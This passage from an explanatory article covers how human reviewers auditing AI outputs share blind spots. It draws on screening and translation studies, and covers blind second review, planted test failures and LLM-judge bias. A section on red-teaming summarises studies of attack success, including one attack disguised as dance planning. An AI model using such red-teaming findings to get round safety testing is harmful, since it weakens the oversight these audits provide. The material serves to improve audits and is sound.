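Most of the rise from 24% to 32% comes from each reviewer missing more failures overall, not from correlation between reviewers. The example raises each reviewer's overall miss rate from 49% to 54%, because the extra dosage errors she misses outnumber the extra invented citations she catches. Two independent reviewers with that miss rate would both miss 29.5% of failures. The remaining 2 points come from both reviewers doing badly on the same kind of failure, which gives their misses a correlation (ρ) of about 0.08. When the reviewers have seen different examples, ρ is about −0.08, and both miss 27.5% of failures.

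A ρ of 0.08 is small compared with the values from breast screening, but it doesn't show how much the mix of failures that get through has changed. Both reviewers now miss nearly half of the dosage errors, about twice as many as before. The team may not notice, because the two reviewers will agree that those outputs are clean.

The result also depends on holding false alarms constant. If both reviewers lower their threshold for invented citations to 1.5 and leave the other threshold at 2, they jointly miss only 15% of failures, and even for dosage errors the share falls slightly, from 24% to 22%. But someone has to check more flags. If the reviewers' false alarms are independent, the share of clean outputs that at least one reviewer flags rises from about 9% to 17%. Quinn and colleagues found signs of this in pairs of readers who both recalled many women for further tests (the equivalent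 of flagging). These pairs disagreed more often, apparently because they recalled different women who didn't have cancer.

### Reading in the same order

Two reviewers who read the same queue in the same order see the same examples just before each output. In Mathur and colleagues' machine-translation data, scores differed by 0.18 standard deviations between translations that followed a good one and those that followed a bad one. Averaging five workers' scores reduced this gap only to 0.14, and averaging fifteen reduced it only to 0.12.

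Averaging removes errors that differ from worker to worker, but not the influence of the previous translation, which was the same for all these workers. Some of the remaining gap could be due to chance, because averaging scores from a shared order also preserves any accidental difference in quality between the two groups of translations. Mathur and colleagues point out that someone could deliberately lower a system's scores by always placing its translations after bad ones. An audit team could do this by accident if it alternated outputs from an old model and a new one, since every output from the new model would follow one from the old.

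Reading outputs in the same order probably only slightly increases the share of failures that two reviewers both miss. Suppose two reviewers with a d′ of 2 each have a threshold of 1.0 for half the failures and 1.5 for the other half, depending on what they have just read. If they read in the same order, their thresholds rise and fall together and they jointly miss 6.0% of failures, compared with 5.5% if they read in unrelated orders.

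A trial in English breast screening found no benefit from having two readers go through the same batch of mammograms in opposite orders. *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings* (Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues, 2016) reports on 1.19 million women, whose mammograms came in batches of about 35. The researchers expected readers to become less alert during a batch, so that with opposite orders at least one reader would be fairly fresh for each woman. Readers detected cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, and disagreed about equally often (3.43% and 3.48%). The confidence interval excludes a gain of more than about 5% in the number of cancers detected.

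At 30 of the 46 centres, the second reader could see the first reader's decision, which might have hidden an effect, but the result was the same at the other 16. The trial is a better test of fatigue than of priming, because readers recalled only about one woman in twenty. A typical batch therefore had one or two recalls, and few cancers can have come immediately after a recall.

### Further checks that share the first reviewer's bias

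Adding more reviewers may not help if they all lean towards the same wrong answer. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for teams that check an existing label by asking more people or language models whether it is right. It uses "bias" to mean a tendency towards a particular answer, which is broader than the response bias that c measures.

In one model, each check either supports or opposes the label. The log odds that a check supports the label are w if the label is right and −w if it is wrong, where w measures how informative the check is. A shared bias in favour of the label adds d to these log odds. If d is greater than w, most checks will support the label even when it is wrong. A team that treats the checks as independent will then become almost certain of a wrong label as it adds checks.

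For example, let w be 1 and d be 2. A check then supports a right label 73% of the time without the bias, and a wrong label 73% of the time with it. Suppose the team initially gives a label even odds of being right, and seven checks out of ten support it. If the team ignores the bias, it multiplies the odds by 2.7 for each supporting check and divides them by 2.7 for each opposing one, and ends up 98% sure that the label is right. If it allows for a 30% chance of a shared bias, its confidence settles at 70% however many checks it adds. A right label without the bias and a wrong label with it would produce the same rate of support, so the team needs a different kind of evidence to tell them apart.

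Yang and colleagues tested their method mainly on language models. In one set of difficult comparisons between two responses, later judges supported the first judge's choice 68.8% of the time when it was right and 68.5% when it was wrong, so their agreement was almost no evidence that the choice was right. The second figure is rough because the first judge was wrong in only 18 cases. In another test, models checked facts using a background text that was sometimes false. One text dated the publication of *The Hobbit* a day late, and two models that read it both supported the wrong label. A third model, which searched for its own evidence without seeing the text, corrected the label.

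Using that independent model only when the method called for it produced no errors on the 40 claims. Using it for every claim also produced no errors, but cost about three times as much. A version of the method that treated the checks as independent made one error, which is too small a difference to show much. With other penalties for errors and unresolved cases, simpler rules sometimes did better.

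Two reviewers who have just seen an invented citation to an unfamiliar journal may both be biased against the next unfamiliar journal they see cited. A third reviewer who has seen the same example will probably agree with them. Looking up the article would show whether it exists, and would take less effort than getting a fourth opinion.

### Red-teamers who repeat what worked

Reviewers can only catch failures in the outputs they review. If a red team never tries a certain kind of attack, every reviewer misses the failures it would have provoked. Designers who have seen an example solution tend to reuse its features, including its flaws, in their own work. Researchers call this design fixation. An example attack could narrow what red-teamers try in the same way.

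Suppose there are ten kinds of attack, and five testers make ten attempts each. If they choose kinds at random, they will almost certainly try all ten. If they have all seen the same example and spend 80% of their attempts on that kind, they will, on average, leave about three of the other nine untried. If each has seen an example of a different kind and spends 80% of their attempts on it, they will leave fewer than two kinds untried on average.

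There is little direct evidence on whether human testers behave like this. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions ranged from no examples to complete worked attacks. They gave an AI attacker 45 versions of real instructions and had it make 22,500 attacks on five models. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions contained examples and 14.4% when they didn't.

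The examples came from only five original sets of instructions, so something else about those sets may explain the difference. A higher success rate also doesn't mean the attacks were more varied, since an attacker could succeed more often by copying one good example. Feffer and colleagues found clearer evidence that the choice of harm matters. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the model under attack (1.31). They conclude that a red-teaming exercise can't show the absence of harms its instructions didn't cover.

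In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) observed 11 people from industry as they tried to attack a model, first by hand and then with AI tools that rewrote their prompts. Several said the AI's suggestions were most useful when they had been repeating the same few strategies. One suggestion was to disguise a request as planning a dance, and a participant developed this into a successful attack. So people seem to get stuck, and an unfamiliar example can help. But the evidence is mostly the participants' own impressions, and they all used the tools in the same order, so some of the benefit may have come from practice.

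AI attackers can also become repetitive. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a finding by Bullwinkel and colleagues that attacks become less varied when an attacking model and a defending model train against each other. In such training, the cause is the reward for successful attacks rather than recent exposure to an example. Human red-teamers who earn prize money for successful attacks have a similar reason to repeat themselves.

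### Separate orders and mixed examples

The easiest remedy is to give each reviewer a different random order, as Mathur and colleagues recommend. Carry-over then differs between reviewers and averages out. Changing the software takes almost no work, but some of the English readers found working in reverse harder because they also had to reverse the paperwork. The English trial and the calculation above both suggest that reviewers will catch only a few more failures. The main benefit is fairer scores for individual outputs, which matters if the team uses those scores to train a model or test an automated scanner.

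A team that groups answers by prompt can keep the benefit of grouping and still shuffle the order of the prompts, and of the answers within each prompt, separately for each reviewer.

Separate orders don't help if all the reviewers saw the same example in training. In the two-detector calculation, giving one reviewer an example of kind A and the other an example of kind B reduces joint misses from 32% to 27%. Showing both reviewers both kinds would be better. If the two examples have equal effects, neither reviewer has a reason to favour one kind, and with false alarms held constant, joint misses return to 24%. The most recent example may still have more effect, so the team could vary the order of the examples between reviewers.

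Good examples of every kind of failure are hard to find, and the team won't have any for kinds it hasn't discovered yet. Reviewers who are allowed a fixed number of false alarms may become less willing to flag those undiscovered kinds, whichever examples they have seen. Feffer and colleagues advise red teams to publish their instructions, or at least describe them, so that readers can interpret the results. A review team could likewise record which examples its reviewers saw.

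### Blind second review

A second reviewer who can see the first one's verdict may simply agree with it. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) examined this in data on 1.12 million women from the same English trial. Second readers who could see the first reader's decision to recall a woman disagreed with it 33.0% of the time, compared with 38.6% for those who couldn't.

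The first reader's decision influenced the second reader much less when it was a pass. At women's first screenings, the second reader recalled 2.3% of the women the first had passed, whether or not she could see the first reader's decision. Hiding the decision therefore seems to have reduced shared false alarms more than shared misses. This is plausible because the first reader passes about 95% of women, so the second reader learns very little from seeing another pass. In a filtered queue where a fifth of outputs are failures, a pass would be more informative and might influence a second reviewer more.

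Centres that hid the first reader's verdict from the second reader recalled fewer women overall (3.96%, compared with 4.16%) and detected about as many cancers. But their first readers, who had no earlier verdict to see, also recalled fewer women, so the centres must have differed in other ways. Cooper and colleagues also cite a Dutch comparison in which screening caught 83% of cancers when the second reader couldn't see the first decision and 76% when she could. Doctors also performed more biopsies on women without cancer when the first decision was hidden.

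A second reading takes much more effort than hiding the first verdict. In the Dutch data from Coolen and colleagues, the second radiologist added 82 cancers to the 616 that the first had found, and 530 false alarms to the first's 2,312. That is about 6.5 false alarms for each extra cancer, compared with 3.8 for the first radiologist. The extra cancers were also more often of a slow-growing type. The first radiologists knew that someone else would read the same images, which may have made them less careful.

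Radiologists account for less than 10% of the cost of a Dutch screening examination, so a second reading adds little to the total. In an audit of AI outputs, reading may be most of the cost, so a second reviewer could nearly double the total. A team that can't afford this for every output could reserve blind second review for the kinds of failure that would do the most harm, or for kinds the first reviewer hasn't seen recently.

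### Planted failures

A team can measure how often its reviewers miss the same failures by planting some, much as airport software inserts false weapons into X-rays of luggage. If a team plants 50 failures and each of two reviewers misses 15, both should miss about 4 or 5 of the same ones if their errors are independent, and about 10 if ρ is 0.5. Fifty planted failures are just about enough to distinguish these two cases but far too few to detect a ρ of 0.08, so a team worried about shared priming should compare joint misses for each kind of failure.

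The translation study by Mathur and colleagues used a more elaborate set of test items. Of every 100 translations, 70 came from translation systems, 10 were deliberately damaged copies of translations in the set, 10 were good human translations, and 10 were exact repeats. The damaged copies are a good test because a worker who can tell good from bad should score the copy lower than the original, however generous her scores are overall. An audit team could do the same by replacing a real citation in a clean answer with an invented one and queuing both versions far enough apart that the reviewer won't remember the first.

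Test items took up 30% of the workers' time in that study. They can also prime reviewers, especially if reviewers learn the correct answer after each one. If a team plants only invented citations, it may cause its reviewers to miss the same dosage errors, which is the problem it wanted to measure. The team should therefore plant several kinds of failure and put them at different places in each reviewer's queue.

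### Breaks and second looks

The evidence for breaks is fairly weak. In the English trial, a single reader recalled 6.4% of women at the start of a batch but 4.6% by the fortieth woman, equivalent to raising her threshold by about 0.16 standard deviations. Yet she detected as many cancers at the end as at the beginning. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues suggest that readers may start with such a low threshold that they miss few additional cancers when they raise it slightly. If so, a break that returned them to their starting threshold might only produce more false alarms. But a batch of 40 takes 20 to 30 minutes, and the researchers didn't record when readers took breaks.

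Breaks may weaken the influence of the last few items, as longer gaps did in the grant interviews. They probably won't change a reviewer's idea of how common failures are, since the shift in the melanoma study persisted after long gaps. If two reviewers share a queue, they should take breaks at different points so that they don't see the same outputs just before or just after a break.

A reviewer who finds a new kind of failure has often already missed others like it. If she catches a share h of such failures and the queue is long enough, she will miss (1 − h)/h of them on average before she catches the first. That average is one if she catches half of them, and nine if she catches only 10%, a plausible rate for something she wasn't looking for. Rereading what she has already reviewed is therefore worthwhile.

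In a shuffled queue, the missed failures could be anywhere before the first one the reviewer caught, so rereading only the last twenty outputs won't find most of them. If the queue is grouped by prompt, earlier answers to the same prompt are the best place to start. For invented citations, she can skip every answer without a reference, and a script could look up the references in the others. For a manipulative tone, she would have to reread everything. The new example may also have lowered her threshold for flagging, so someone who hasn't seen it should check what she flags.

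The team must also decide whether to tell the other reviewers about the new kind of failure. They might learn a useful check from a warning, such as looking up every citation, but it would also prime them all in the same way at the same time. As a compromise, the team could ask one person to search the whole batch for the new failure while the others continue as before. This requires one extra reading of the relevant outputs, and the others have no new reason to become stricter about everything else.
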